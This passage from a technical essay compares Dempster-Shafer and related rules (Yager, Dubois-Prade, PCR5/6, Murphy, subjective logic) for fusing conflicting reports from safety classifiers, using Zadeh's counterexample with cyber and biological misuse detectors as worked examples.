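Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that Zadeh's result comes from a poor model of the situation, not from Dempster's rule. For the two guards, one better model needs neither a floor nor a discount. A specialist in cyber misuse compares "cyber" with "not cyber", so the 0.01 it does not give to cyber belongs on {biological, benign}. The original masses put that 0.01 on benign alone, which turned "probably cyber, but perhaps not" into "certainly not biological". The other guard's 0.01 likewise belongs on {cyber, benign}. With these changes, Dempster's rule gives each hazard 0.4975 and benign 0.005.

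Another model gives each guard its own frame, {cyber, benign} for one and {biological, benign} for the other, and links them in a small network. Under this link, the true answer is whichever one the first guard's evidence supports or whichever one the second's supports. Applying Dempster's rule throughout the network puts 0.98 on {cyber, biological} and gives benign a belief of 0.0001 and a plausibility of about 0.02. In the doctors' example, the 0.98 goes to "meningitis or concussion", so the patient almost certainly has one of the two likely diseases.

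This network assumes only that at least one source is right, and this caution weakens the result even when the detectors agree. When two detectors both report (0.9, 0, 0.1), the same construction gives harmful only 0.81, less than either detector alone, while Dempster's rule gives 0.99 under its usual assumptions. If one detector had no evidence, the construction would discard the other's report completely.

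| How the service models the two reports | Belief in "harmful" | Belief in "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Masses as first stated | 0 | 1 |
| Floor of 0.001 under every answer | 0.952 | 0.048 |
| Each guard discounted by 10% | 0.937 | 0.010 |
| Remaining 0.01 placed on "not this hazard" | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| At least one guard is right | 0.980 | 0.0001 |

All four alternatives reverse the original verdict, and they agree closely enough that a service would refuse the exchange under any of them.

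A modeller still has to assume something about how an unreliable source behaves. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) examines 21 models of a source's behavior when there are two possible answers. Suppose two sources, each reliable with probability 0.9, contradict each other, and we have no prior probability. If we know nothing about what an unreliable source reports, the paper's formula gives (0.474, 0.474, 0.053), the familiar result for the opposed case. If an unreliable source reports at random with even odds, the result is about (0.486, 0.486, 0.027). If it always reports the opposite of the truth, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Haenni and Hartmann think the choice of model depends on the application.

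Critics reply that this makes the theory too easy to defend. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that the theory gives users no way to know beforehand whether to trust the rule's result, and that discounting must not be used to repair a bad result after it appears. The second complaint is fair against anyone who discounts only when the answer looks wrong, but it has less force against a service that sets its floors and discounts in advance from measured error rates and applies them to every report.

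The first complaint is harder to dismiss. Raising the floor from one in a million to one in a thousand cuts the mass on benign from 0.98 to 0.05, and a service would need many labelled exchanges to know which floor is right for its guards. A good model avoids the absurd answer, but the result can still depend heavily on numbers that are very hard to measure.

### Independence, elimination and Bayes' rule

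Dependence between the guards cannot explain this example. Denœux (2007) points out in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* that Dempster's rule assumes distinct bodies of evidence and that real evidence is often not distinct. But with the masses as stated, "benign" from both guards is the only pair that does not contradict itself. Conditioning on consistency therefore leaves only that pair, no matter how the guards' errors are related, provided the pair has nonzero probability.

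The rule can also be right to make an unlikely answer certain. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, A, B or C. Ann has looked in B and found it empty, and a rumor makes her 99% sure that the prize is in A. Ben has looked in A and found it empty, and a different rumor makes him 99% sure that it is in B. Each gives C only 1%, but if both are right about what they saw, the prize must be in C. The rule reaches that answer by eliminating A and B.

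Dezert and Smarandache also consider the version where each source divides its mass equally, half on its own answer and half on the shared one. They still find certainty in the shared answer unacceptable. This version seems to me to help the other side

, because neither source thinks the shared answer unlikely, and each simply removes one of the alternatives to it.

Like Dempster's rule, Bayes' rule makes benign certain on Zadeh's numbers, if each guard started from equal prior probabilities for the three answers and the guards' evidence is independent given the true answer. Bayes' rule then multiplies the guards' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results, as Dempster's rule does when no mass is undecided.

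Dezert, Tchamova and Han note in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example* that the two rules give different results when the prior is informative. This does not help here, because a different prior only rescales the products, and a product of zero stays zero. Haenni and Hartmann make the same point about a prior of 0 or 1, which no number of reports can change.

The logit average also has this weakness if we extend it to three answers, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Only the linear average avoids it, giving 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. So anyone who rejects Dempster's rule because of this example must also reject Bayesian updating, or explain why the same multiplication is acceptable there. Bayesians usually avoid the problem by giving nonzero probability to anything that is merely unlikely, and users of belief functions can do the same.

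Some proposed replacements keep the veto, though their proponents don't acknowledge it. Bychkova and colleagues recommend possibility theory, which gives each answer a degree of possibility and combines two sources by taking the smaller degree. In their worked table, each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a possibility of zero, so the smaller value is zero for both meningitis and concussion, and the tumor is again the only diagnosis still possible. Yet they report that meningitis and concussion both remain fully possible after combination. Their advice to report the conflict mass as a warning is sound, and it does not depend on possibility theory.

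### Zadeh's restriction on combining evidence

Zadeh himself concluded that some evidence should not be combined at all. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a 1986 paper later put online, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) call the rescaling step "open to question", particularly for ordinary probability distributions. They imagine a table with one row per individual and one column per source, where an entry's mass is the share of rows containing it. Two sources can be combined only if some arrangement of the rows makes their entries overlap in every row.

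The doctors fail this test because the first doctor's "meningitis" overlaps with nothing in the second doctor's column. The opposed case fails too. Nine tenths of the rows contain "harmful" in one column and nine tenths contain "benign" in the other, so at least eight tenths must contain both. If we halve our trust in each detector, as in the earlier discounting example, they pass, because each has enough undecided entries to pair with the other's committed ones.

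This restriction prevents the absurd result but excludes far too much. In another of Zadeh and Ralescu's examples, one source assigns 2/3 and 1/3 to two mutually exclusive answers, and the other assigns them 1/3 and 2/3. They conclude that these sources cannot be combined either. By the same reasoning, two detectors that divide all their mass between "harmful" and "benign" could be combined only if their scores were identical.

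Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replies with a different relational model, in which masses are conditional distributions. It shows that Zadeh's restriction does not affect Dempster's rule in that model. The dispute is partly about what a mass represents. A contradictory row is a defect in the data if 0.99 is a share of actual records, but if 0.99 is the chance that a report is reliable, as in Shafer's coded messages, a contradictory pair is only a possibility that the evidence has ruled out.

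### Wang's inconsistency argument

Pei Wang's objection does not depend on zeros or on strong conflict. Wang (2013), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a conference paper from 1994, takes four claims from the theory and argues that they cannot all be true:

1. The chance of an answer is the long-run share of outcomes that favor it.
2. When that chance is known, it should be the degree of belief.
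3. Weights of evidence from distinct sources add up.
4. Dempster's rule is the correct way to combine evidence.

Here the weight w of a piece of evidence is related to the support s that it gives by s = 1 − e^(−w), the only relation that makes weights add when Dempster's rule combines supports for the same answer. If w⁺ is the total weight for "harmful" and w⁻ the total weight for "benign", then

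Bel(H) = (e^(w⁺) − 1) / (e^(w⁺) + e^(w⁻) − 1)

Suppose reviewers examine 100 similar requests and find 60 harmful, and each finding gives a support of 0.1 to the corresponding answer. The belief in "harmful" is then about 0.89. With 600 harmful out of 1,000, it is almost exactly 1. The share is still 60%, but the belief depends on the difference between the total weights for the two answers, which grows as findings are added. If the share of harmful requests and the weight per finding stay fixed, the belief can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 in the limit, apart from the special case in which the two total weights stay a constant distance apart.

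This near-certainty is correct if the 1,000 outcomes are independent readings of one exchange by a weak sensor, and Bayes' rule would also produce it. It is wrong if the outcomes come from 1,000 different requests and we want to know how often such requests are harmful. That question needs a frame of possible rates instead of the frame {harmful, benign} for a single exchange.

Wang considers this solution but finds it unattractive, because it requires choosing a finite list of possible rates in advance and probabilities would no longer be a special case of belief functions. His argument does succeed against treating known frequencies as belief functions and then combining them, the mistake that earlier turned two base rates of 0.001 into one in a million. That mistake is a more common danger for safety detectors than Zadeh's example, since calibrated scores are meant to match frequencies.

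### A second source with no effect

Tchamova and Dezert give an example in which the combined result matches the first source's report at any level of conflict. On the frame {malware, fraud, benign}, suppose the first guard puts 0.6 on malware and 0.4 on {malware, fraud}. The second puts 0.7 on benign, 0.2 on {malware, fraud} and 0.1 on the whole frame. The conflict mass is 0.7. After rescaling, malware has 0.6 and {malware, fraud} has 0.4, as in the first guard's report. The result would be the same if the second guard put 0.01 or 0.98 on benign, as long as it left some mass on each of its other two sets.

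Tchamova and Dezert say that the first guard has "dictatorial power", although both guards are supposed to be equally reliable. They reject the obvious defence, which is that the first guard has ruled out "benign" completely and the second has nothing to add because it does not distinguish malware from fraud. They argue that the first guard has only partial knowledge, so its exclusion of "benign" should not be final.

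They are right that no real guard should be able to rule out a label regardless of what the other guard reports, but that is an objection to the first guard's masses, since a plausibility of zero means exactly that in the theory. If the service discounts the first guard by 1%, the second guard's report affects the result, and a stronger report has a larger effect. Benign gets about 0.02 when the second guard puts 0.7 on it, and about 0.33 when the second guard puts 0.98 on it and 0.01 on each of its other sets.

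Aragão and Alcântara (2024), in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem*, use this example to test new combination methods. They count a method as successful if its result differs from the first source's report. Their method meets this criterion, but it still gives the excluded answer exactly zero.

Tchamova and Dezert also argue that the theory contradicts itself, because it lets each source rule out possibilities absolutely but gives no result when two sources together rule out every possibility. This seems too strong. Two sources that are certain of incompatible things cannot both be reliable, so the rule's assumptions have failed and an undefined result is reasonable. Bayes' rule is also undefined in this situation.

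### The circuit experiment

Dezert and colleagues also tried to settle the matter physically by designing a circuit with a 6-volt battery, three LEDs labelled A, B and C, and two branches that could power the LEDs separately or together. Each LED's share of the current represents a mass in a version of Zadeh's example that uses 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.99 and 0.01.

| Branches switched on | Lamp A | Lamp B | Lamp C | Shares of current |
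|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32.5 mA | 0 mA | 3.6 mA | 0.9, 0, 0.1 |
| Second | 0 mA | 32.5 mA | 3.6 mA | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Both | 32.5 mA | 32.5 mA | 6.9 mA | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |

Dezert and colleagues used circuit-simulation software to obtain the combined currents. Dempster's rule would have assigned all the current to lamp C, and they conclude that the rule does not agree with natural physical fusion. They acknowledge that the simulated result matches simple averaging.

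The circuit could hardly have done anything but average. Both branches feed the same lamps, so their currents add, and because the branches carry equal total current, each lamp's share of the combined current is the average of its shares in the two branches. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether averaging is the right way to combine evidence. The circuit also lacks the central feature of Zadeh's example, because all three lamps can be lit at once, whereas the patient has only one of the three diseases.

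A different apparatus would give the opposite result. Suppose one colored filter passes 90% of red light, no blue and 10% of green, and another passes no red, 90% of blue and 10% of green. If white light shines through both in turn, the fractions multiply, and only green comes out. Neither the filters nor the circuit shows whether Dempster's rule is right, because we chose each apparatus.

### What remains once the zeros are gone

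Zadeh's example is a good reason not to feed raw classifier outputs into Dempster's rule and act on the rescaled result. A zero that comes from a missing label or an overconfident score can rule out a category no matter how many other detectors support it. The example does not show that multiplying and rescaling is wrong when sources give zero only to categories they have good grounds to exclude. When sources lack those grounds, the example is an equally strong objection to Bayes' rule.

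Zadeh's counterexample also needs at least three possible answers. With only two, harmful and benign, Dempster's rule is undefined when each detector rules out the other's answer. One detector can still veto the other's answer in the two-answer case. If one reports (1, 0, 0) and the other reports (0, 0.9, 0.1), the combined result is (1, 0, 0).

The repaired versions of the example are a bigger problem than the original for keeping missing evidence apart from conflicting evidence. With a floor of 0.001, the guards' combined masses of 0.476, 0.476 and 0.048 are sensible, but κ is still about 0.998, and dividing by 1 − κ removes it from the result. A single guard that classified a request as dangerous but could not identify the hazard might output the same three numbers. Better inputs correct the verdict but do not reveal the disagreement, so a service that does not store κ needs a rule that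 assigns the conflicting mass elsewhere instead of removing it.

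## Later combination rules and where each sends the conflict

Most of the rules that researchers proposed after Zadeh's example begin with the same multiplication as Dempster's rule and differ only in where they put the conflict mass κ. Smarandache and Dezert, in *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*, give one formula that covers much of this family. They trace it to Toshiyuki Inagaki and to later, independent work by Lefèvre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe:

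m(A) = m∩(A) + w(A) · κ

Here m∩(A) is the sum of the mass products for sets whose intersection is exactly A, before any rescaling. The weight w(A) is the share of the conflict assigned to A, and the weights add up to one.

In the opposed case, m∩ is (0.09, 0.09, 0.01) and κ is 0.81, so the weights determine where about four fifths of the total goes. Dempster's rule distributes this share in proportion to m∩. Smarandache and Dezert point out that infinitely many other choices are possible. A proposed rule therefore needs some argument for its weights.

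In the guard version of Zadeh's example, κ is 0.9999. The conflict between the guards' two strong reports, one for cyber and one for biological misuse, accounts for 0.9801 of it. Each strong report also conflicts with the other guard's 0.01 for benign, which adds 0.0099 twice. Only 0.0001, where both guards support benign, is free of conflict.

### Leaving the conflict on the empty set

Philippe Smets's unnormalised rule omits the division and leaves the conflict on the empty set ∅, the set that contains no answer:

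m(A) = m∩(A) for every non-empty A, and m(∅) = κ

The opposed case becomes (0.09, 0.09, 0.01), with 0.81 on the empty set. Combining the two guards gives 0.0001 for benign and 0.9999 on the empty set.

Smets (1990) distinguished a closed world, in which the frame lists every possible answer, from an open world, in which the true answer may be missing. In an open world, mass on the empty set can be read as support for an answer that nobody listed. This makes some sense for hazards, since no list of them is complete. If two guards disagree over whether an exchange is cyber or biological misuse, it may in fact be fraud. The reading makes very little sense on the frame {harmful, benign}, because an exchange that is not harmful is benign by definition. The 0.81 must then come from a detector error or from the two detectors applying different policies.

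Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm*, start from Smets's second reading, in which a large mass on the empty set is a warning that the combined result contradicts much of what went into it. They add a good reason not to spread this mass over the answers. A source that disagrees with all the others may be broken, but it may also be the only one that has the relevant information, like a sensor with a clear view of a target when the others are blocked. The safety equivalent would be the only guard that can process the language of the request.

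Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, defend the rule more formally, using the principle of least commitment, under which belief should never exceed what the available information justifies. Any mass function with some undecided mass breaks down into elementary items of evidence, each with a weight, where smaller weights mean stronger evidence. A detector that reports (0.9, 0, 0.1) has one such item, for "harmful", with a weight of 0.1. The unnormalised rule multiplies weights, so two such detectors give a combined weight of 0.01 and a mass of 0.99 on harmful. Pichon and Denœux prove that this is the least committed of the rules that work on these weights and leave a report unchanged when the other source provides no evidence. They also note that earlier formal arguments for "Dempster's rule" actually justify the unnormalised version specifically.

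This argument is weaker than it sounds. By the paper's orderings, moving mass from the empty set to the whole frame makes a result *less* committed, so least commitment alone would favor a rule that turns the conflict into ignorance. Only the restriction to rules that work on the weights excludes such a rule, and service designers who don't need that restriction have no reason to accept the conclusion.

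The alarm also has to be read in time. To reach a decision, Smets converts masses into what he called the pignistic probability, which divides each set's mass equally among its members after rescaling by 1 − m(∅):

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / (|A| · (1 − m(∅))), over all non-empty A that contain x

*Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (Martin, 2019) observes that this step hides the conflict. For the two guards, it divides 0.0001 by 0.0001 and gives benign a probability of 1, the same result as in Zadeh's example. Smets's rule therefore has no advantage over Dempster's for anyone who looks only at the final probability.

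### Moving the conflict to ignorance

Ronald Yager proposed in 1987 to add the conflict to the ignorance mass:

m(Θ) = m∩(Θ) + κ, and m(A) = m∩(A) for every other non-empty A

Yager argued that a contradiction makes the result unreliable, so the contradictory part should count as knowing nothing. The opposed case becomes (0.09, 0.09, 0.82).

For the two guards, Yager's rule gives 0.0001 to benign and 0.9999 to the whole frame. This result is no longer absurd, but it loses a lot of information. Both guards assigned almost all their belief to some kind of misuse, yet the combined belief that the exchange is harmful is zero. The loss depends on the frame. If the service merges the two hazards into "harmful" before combining, the guards no longer contradict each other about whether the exchange is harmful, and Yager's rule gives "harmful" 0.98.

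Didier Dubois and Henri Prade published a more discriminating version in 1988. They assumed that both sources are right when their reports are compatible and that one of them is right when they are not. If one source supports X and the other supports Y, and X and Y have no answer in common, the truth should lie somewhere in X or Y together. The product therefore goes to the union:

m(A) = m∩(A) + Σ m₁(X) · m₂(Y), over all incompatible pairs whose union is A

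For the guards, the main product of 0.9801 goes to {cyber, biological}. Each product of 0.0099 goes to a pair consisting of one hazard and benign, and benign alone keeps 0.0001. This gives the sensible answer that the exchange is almost certainly one of the two hazards, but we don't know which. Merging the hazards into harmful before combining gives harmful the same 0.9801, so the answer doesn't change with the frame.

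This refinement makes no difference when there are only two answers, because the union of {harmful} and {benign} is the whole frame. The rule then coincides with Yager's, and the opposed case again gives (0.09, 0.09, 0.82).

### Dividing the conflict among the answers

Smarandache and Dezert take the opposite approach and return the conflict to the answers that caused it. They proposed a numbered series of proportional conflict redistribution (PCR) rules. The fifth, PCR5, splits each contradictory product in proportion to the two masses that produced it. Martin and Osswald (2007), in *Toward a combination rule to deal with partial conflict and specificity*, give the formula for two sources:

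m(X) = m∩(X) + Σ [ m₁(X)² · m₂(Y) / (m₁(X) + m₂(Y)) + m₂(X)² · m₁(Y) / (m₂(X) + m₁(Y)) ], over all Y incompatible with X

In the opposed case, PCR5 splits the 0.81 of conflict equally because the two masses that produced it are both 0.9. Each answer gets 0.405, and the result is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). For the guards, PCR5 gives about 0.4999 to each hazard and 0.0003 to benign. Smarandache calls PCR5 "the most exact way of redistribution", meaning that only the sets involved in a contradiction receive mass from it.

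Martin and Osswald's PCR6 gives the same result as PCR5 for two detectors. With more, the rules differ in how they treat detectors that agree. Suppose two detectors each put 0.9 on harmful and a third puts 0.9 on benign, giving a contradictory product of 0.729. PCR6 adds the masses on the same side, so harmful gets two thirds of the product. PCR5 multiplies them, which splits the product between harmful and benign in the ratio 0.81 to 0.9. Harmful then gets slightly less than half, although two of the three detectors reported it. This result is hard to defend and is a good reason to prefer PCR6.

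C. K. Murphy's method, from 2000, reduces the conflict before combining anything. It averages the n mass functions, then combines the average with itself n − 1 times by Dempster's rule. Averaging alone can handle contradictions, but the repeated combination is needed for agreeing sources to reinforce each other. (Smarandache and Dezert describe Murphy's rule as a plain average, which is only the first step.) In the opposed case, the average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Combining it with itself leaves 0.2925 on each answer and 0.01 undecided, and dividing by the total of 0.595 gives (0.492, 0.492, 0.017). For the guards, the result is 0.4999 for each hazard and 0.0002 for benign.

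Murphy's method fails in the simplest case of missing evidence. If one detector reports (0.9, 0, 0.1) and the other has no evidence, the average is (0.45, 0, 0.55) and the result is (0.70, 0, 0.30). The missing evidence has lowered the belief in harm from 0.9 to 0.7, much as a logit of 0 lowered the result in Anthropic's weighted average.

PCR6 has a related fault that appears only with three or more detectors. When a third detector contributes undecided mass to a contradictory product, the formula gives the whole frame a share of that product. In a three-expert example by Martin and Osswald, a quarter of one such product goes to the whole frame, although the undecided expert contradicted nobody. Adding a silent detector to the opposed case changes the result from (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) to (0.350, 0.350, 0.299). Smarandache and Dezert call the same fault in the first rule of their series a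 "severe drawback".

### What the combined masses no longer show

The next table collects the results. Its last column converts the guards' combined masses into a pignistic probability that the exchange is benign.

| Rule | Where the conflict goes | Opposed case | Guard version of Zadeh's example | Probability of benign, guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | all surviving sets, by rescaling | (0.474, 0.474, 0.053) | benign 1 | 1 |
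| Smets | the empty set | (0.09, 0.09, 0.01), empty set 0.81 | benign 0.0001, empty set 0.9999 | 1 |
| Yager | the whole frame | (0.09, 0.09, 0.82) | benign 0.0001, whole frame 0.9999 | 0.33 |
| Dubois and Prade | the union of the two sets in conflict | (0.09, 0.09, 0.82) | {cyber, biological} 0.9801, each hazard with benign 0.0099, benign 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| PCR5 and PCR6 | the two sets in conflict, in proportion | (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | each hazard 0.4999, benign 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
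| Murphy | reduced by averaging, then rescaled | (0.492, 0.492, 0.017) | each hazard 0.4999, benign 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The last three rules are enough if the aim is only to avoid the absurd verdict in Zadeh's example. Yager's 0.33 is an artefact of sharing the undecided mass equally among three answers, so a longer list of hazards would lower it.

The repairs do badly at keeping missing evidence apart from conflicting evidence. Suppose one detector has weak evidence on both sides and reports (0.09, 0.09, 0.82), while a second has no evidence. Their reports don't conflict, yet Yager's rule returns (0.09, 0.09, 0.82), the same output it gives for two strong detectors that contradict each other. So when there are only two possible answers, Yager's rule loses the distinction that belief functions were supposed to preserve. Dubois and Prade's rule does too, because it is identical in that case.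 The problem gets worse as the conflict grows. If the opposed detectors each assign 0.99 to their own answer, the result is (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), which is almost what a detector with no evidence would report.

PCR5 and Murphy's method can create the opposite confusion, between conflict and agreement on an even mix. Suppose both detectors have good evidence of an even mix and report (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Although the reports are identical, PCR5 gives (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) and Murphy's method gives (0.492, 0.492, 0.017), the same results as in the opposed case. Murphy's method gives the same result for both pairs because it combines their averages, which are equal.

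Dubois and Prade's rule also loses information on the longer frame. A single guard that recognizes misuse but cannot tell cyber from biological might put 0.98 on {cyber, biological}. The combined masses therefore do not show whether one guard was vague or two specific guards disagreed. This loss matters less, because the exchange is harmful either way.

Recording κ beside the result restores the distinction between conflicting and missing evidence. Yager's rule gives (0.09, 0.09, 0.82) both when the detectors are opposed and when one has weak mixed evidence and the other has none, but κ is 0.81 in the first case and 0 in the second. A service that stores κ can also convert between three of the rules. Subtracting κ from Yager's ignorance mass gives Smets's masses, and so does multiplying Dempster's masses by 1 − κ, provided κ is below 1. The choice among Dempster, Smets and Yager is then mostly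 a choice of how to display the same four numbers.

### Results that depend on the order

Dempster's rule and Smets's rule are associative, so a service can combine its detectors in any grouping and get the same answer. The other rules are not associative, because each reassigns the conflict before the next report arrives.

When Yager's rule combines reports one at a time, the result depends on their order. Suppose two detectors each report (0.9, 0, 0.1) and a third reports (0, 0.9, 0.1). If the two agreeing reports are combined first, they give (0.99, 0, 0.01), and adding the dissenting report then moves most of the belief to ignorance, leaving 0.10 on harmful. If the dissenting report comes second, the first two reports give (0.09, 0.09, 0.82). The last report conflicts with little of that result, so it raises harmful to 0.83.

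| Rule | Mass on harmful, dissenter last | Dissenter second | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| Smets | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Yager; Dubois and Prade | 0.099 | 0.828 | 0.099 |
| PCR6 | 0.566 | 0.791 | 0.662 |
| Murphy | 0.540 | 0.859 | 0.842 |

Order-dependent rules give the last report too much influence. A system that always runs a lightweight probe before a compute-heavy classifier would at least be consistent, but one that combines reports as they arrive could reach different verdicts on the same exchange because one detector was slow.

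Kenn and colleagues proposed a new combination rule for choosing breast cancer treatments. In *On Kenn's Rule of Combination Applied to Breast Cancer Precision Therapy*, Dezert and Tchamova (2023) used a simple counterexample to show that the rule is not associative, so its results depend heavily on the order in which sources are combined, which is chosen ad hoc.

The service can fix this by waiting for all the reports and redistributing the conflict once, as in the last column. For Yager's rule, it needs to keep only the unnormalised masses and κ, which it can update in any order. For Dubois and Prade's rule and PCR6, it needs to keep the individual reports, because where each product goes depends on which sets contradicted each other.

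Yager's rule has another weakness once the order dependence is removed. It gives harmful a mass of 0.09 when one detector reports it and one dissents, and 0.099 when a second detector also reports it. A single strong dissenter keeps the mass on harmful below 0.1, however many detectors report harmful. Dempster's rule gives the two-to-one majority 0.91, as one would expect from three independent detectors of equal quality.

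### Conflict among detectors that agree

Storing κ or leaving it on the empty set is not a complete solution, because κ does not measure disagreement. We saw that two identical reports of (0.5, 0.5, 0) have a κ of 0.50. The problem grows with the number of detectors. If ten detectors all report (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), any pair of them has a κ of only 0.12, but the unnormalised rule applied to all ten puts 0.65 on the empty set. That is slightly more than the 0.64 it puts there for two detectors in direct opposition, (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 0.2).

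Martin uses the term "auto-conflict" for the conflict of a mass function with copies of itself. It never decreases as copies are added, and it approaches 1 for any source that supports incompatible answers at all.

Lefèvre and Elouedi show that the unnormalised rule can put a large mass on the empty set even when the sources are similar. They combined five similar mass functions on three possible answers, each with between 0.50 and 0.60 on the same answer, and the rule put 0.9317 on the empty set. When they added a sixth source that gave that answer no mass, the figure rose to 0.9911. A service using this figure to detect conflict would have raised an alarm both times, and its operators could easily have missed the difference between the two cases.

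Their own rule blends the unnormalised rule with Dempster's:

m = D · m(unnormalised) + (1 − D) · m(Dempster)

Here D is the largest distance between any two of the reports. They use a distance by Jousselme and colleagues, which for two answers simplifies to

d = √( ((h₁ − h₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²) / 2 )

where h and b are the masses on harmful and benign. Identical reports have a distance of zero, so they leave nothing on the empty set. In the six-source example, the alarm rises from 0.11 to 0.56 when the dissenter joins, a change that nobody would miss. The opposed case gets 0.73.

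However, the distance between a committed detector and a silent one is not zero. If we add one silent detector to the ten that report (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), D rises from 0 to 0.43 and the mass on the empty set from 0 to 0.28. This mass is meant to serve as an alarm for conflict, but here it rises because evidence is missing. Lefèvre and Elouedi correctly state that a silent source has no effect when there are only two sources, but this no longer holds when the rule takes the largest distance among many sources.

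Two of Martin's conditions for a measure of conflict matter most here. Identical reports should have no conflict, which rules out κ. A report should also have no conflict with one that includes it, in the way that the whole frame includes every answer, which rules out using a distance alone. Martin multiplies the distance by 1 − δ, where δ is the share of pairs of sets, one from each report, in which the first report's set lies inside the second's. Martin calculates this share in both directions and uses the larger one.

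| Pair of reports | κ | Distance | Martin's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0, 0.1) and silent | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0, 0.1) twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) twice | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposed | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Martin's measure is the only one that is above zero in the opposed case and zero in all the others. But it is fragile, because δ counts sets regardless of how much mass they carry. If the silent detector in the second row puts 0.001 on benign, Martin's measure rises from 0 to 0.32, while κ rises only to 0.0009. Martin also offers a looser version of δ, in which each set needs to lie inside at least one set of the other report. That version is useless for this purpose, because any detector that leaves some mass undecided then includes every other report, and the opposed case gets a conflict of zero.

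κ measures conflict well between two detectors that each support only one answer, because such detectors have no auto-conflict. With many detectors, or with detectors that split their support, keeping the individual reports and comparing them directly is safer than relying on any single number.

### A fault in the rule or in the model

Rolf Haenni thought that much of this work changed the combination rule when the fault was in the model. Haenni (2002), *Are alternatives to Dempster's rule of combination real alternatives*, replied to a paper on conflict management by Lefèvre and colleagues. Denœux cites Haenni's paper for the argument that problems with Dempster's rule often come from an incorrect or incomplete model, and that the rule often gives reasonable results when people apply it properly. In a 1999 email, Haenni had agreed with a colleague who, after getting a nonsensical answer,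 goes back to the model to find where it came from. Sometimes the model needs changing, and sometimes the answer turns out to make sense.

Dubois and Prade's result for the two guards supports Haenni. Their rule gives the same masses as the small network that assumes at least one source is right, which is worked out for the doctors in R package dst's *Zadeh Example*. The results match because Dubois and Prade make the same assumption whenever two reports conflict. The remodelled network has the advantage that its assumption is explicit and so open to question.

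Pichon, Destercke and Burger, in *A consistency-specificity trade-off to select source behavior in information fusion*, generalize this idea. They argue that combining information always requires assumptions about the sources, such as whether each is relevant and truthful, and they make these assumptions an explicit input. Stronger assumptions give more specific results but risk contradiction. They measure consistency by the highest plausibility of any answer. If we assume that both detectors in the opposed case are relevant and truthful, consistency is only 0.10. If we assume only that at least one is, consistency rises to 1, but the combined result, (0, 0, 1), is uninformative.

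Haenni's objection works well against the guard example, where the zeros were a modelling mistake, but less well against the opposed case. In the opposed case, each report already allows for a one-in-ten chance that its detector is unreliable, the frame is right, and Dempster's rule gives the correct answer under its assumptions. A better model of the detectors would not restore the record of their disagreement, because the rule itself includes the division that removes it.

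An analyst with one puzzling diagnosis can rethink the model, but a service that screens exchanges automatically has to fix its procedure in advance. Pichon and Denœux concede that rules without a full theoretical justification may still be useful for combining classifiers, and they cite Dubois and Prade's view that artificial intelligence needs more flexibility than a single rule allows.

Even so, Haenni's demand for a model is a fair test of the alternatives, and not all of them pass. Dubois and Prade's rule corresponds to the claim that one of the detectors is right when they conflict, which a service can check against labelled exchanges. PCR5 and PCR6 have no corresponding claim about how detectors fail. Their justification concerns which sets should receive the mass, so a service cannot use measured error rates to check whether splitting the 0.81 equally was correct.

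## Subjective logic: opinions that count evidence

The numbers in subjective logic stand for amounts of evidence, whereas PCR5 and PCR6 have no model of what their numbers stand for. Audun Jøsang, now a computer scientist at the University of Oslo, had the idea in 1996 as a doctoral student, when he needed a formal way to represent trust. His book *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) brings together twenty years of work on it.

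The basic object is an opinion, which consists of a belief b, a disbelief d, an uncertainty u and a base rate a. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to one. For the claim that an exchange is harmful, they are the same three numbers as in the triple (harmful, benign, undecided). The base rate is the probability of harm before any evidence about this exchange arrives, and it determines how much of the uncertainty counts towards harm:

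P = b + a · u

This is the projected probability. With a base rate of 0.5, the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1) projects to 0.95 and (0, 0, 1) projects to 0.5. If one exchange in a thousand is harmful, the opinion of a detector with no evidence projects to 0.001, but its uncertainty of 1 still shows that the evidence is missing. Smets refused to add 0.15 to a witness's 0.7 because the 0.15 came from the population, not the witness. Subjective logic keeps the evidence and the base rate separate and combines them only when someone needs a probability.

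### From counts to opinions

Suppose a detector's evidence amounts to r observations that favor "harmful" and s that favor "benign". Then

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Converting an opinion back to evidence counts gives r = 2b/u and s = 2d/u. A detector's report of (0.9, 0, 0.1) is therefore equivalent to 18 observations for "harmful" and none for "benign", since 18/20 = 0.9 and 2/20 = 0.1.

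Uncertainty depends only on the total number of observations, so it falls as Keynes's weight rises. The analyst who reviewed 100 requests and found 50 harmful has the opinion (0.490, 0.490, 0.020), and the one who reviewed none has (0, 0, 1). Both opinions project to a probability of 0.5.

The 2 in the formulas is the prior weight, W. The tutorial *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) explains that this value treats every possible rate of harm as equally likely before any observations, and that a larger value would make opinions respond too slowly to new observations. With W = 10, the same 18 observations would give only (0.643, 0, 0.357).

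Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown rate between 0 and 1. Here the rate p is the share of exchanges like this one that are harmful, and the height of the curve at p is proportional to

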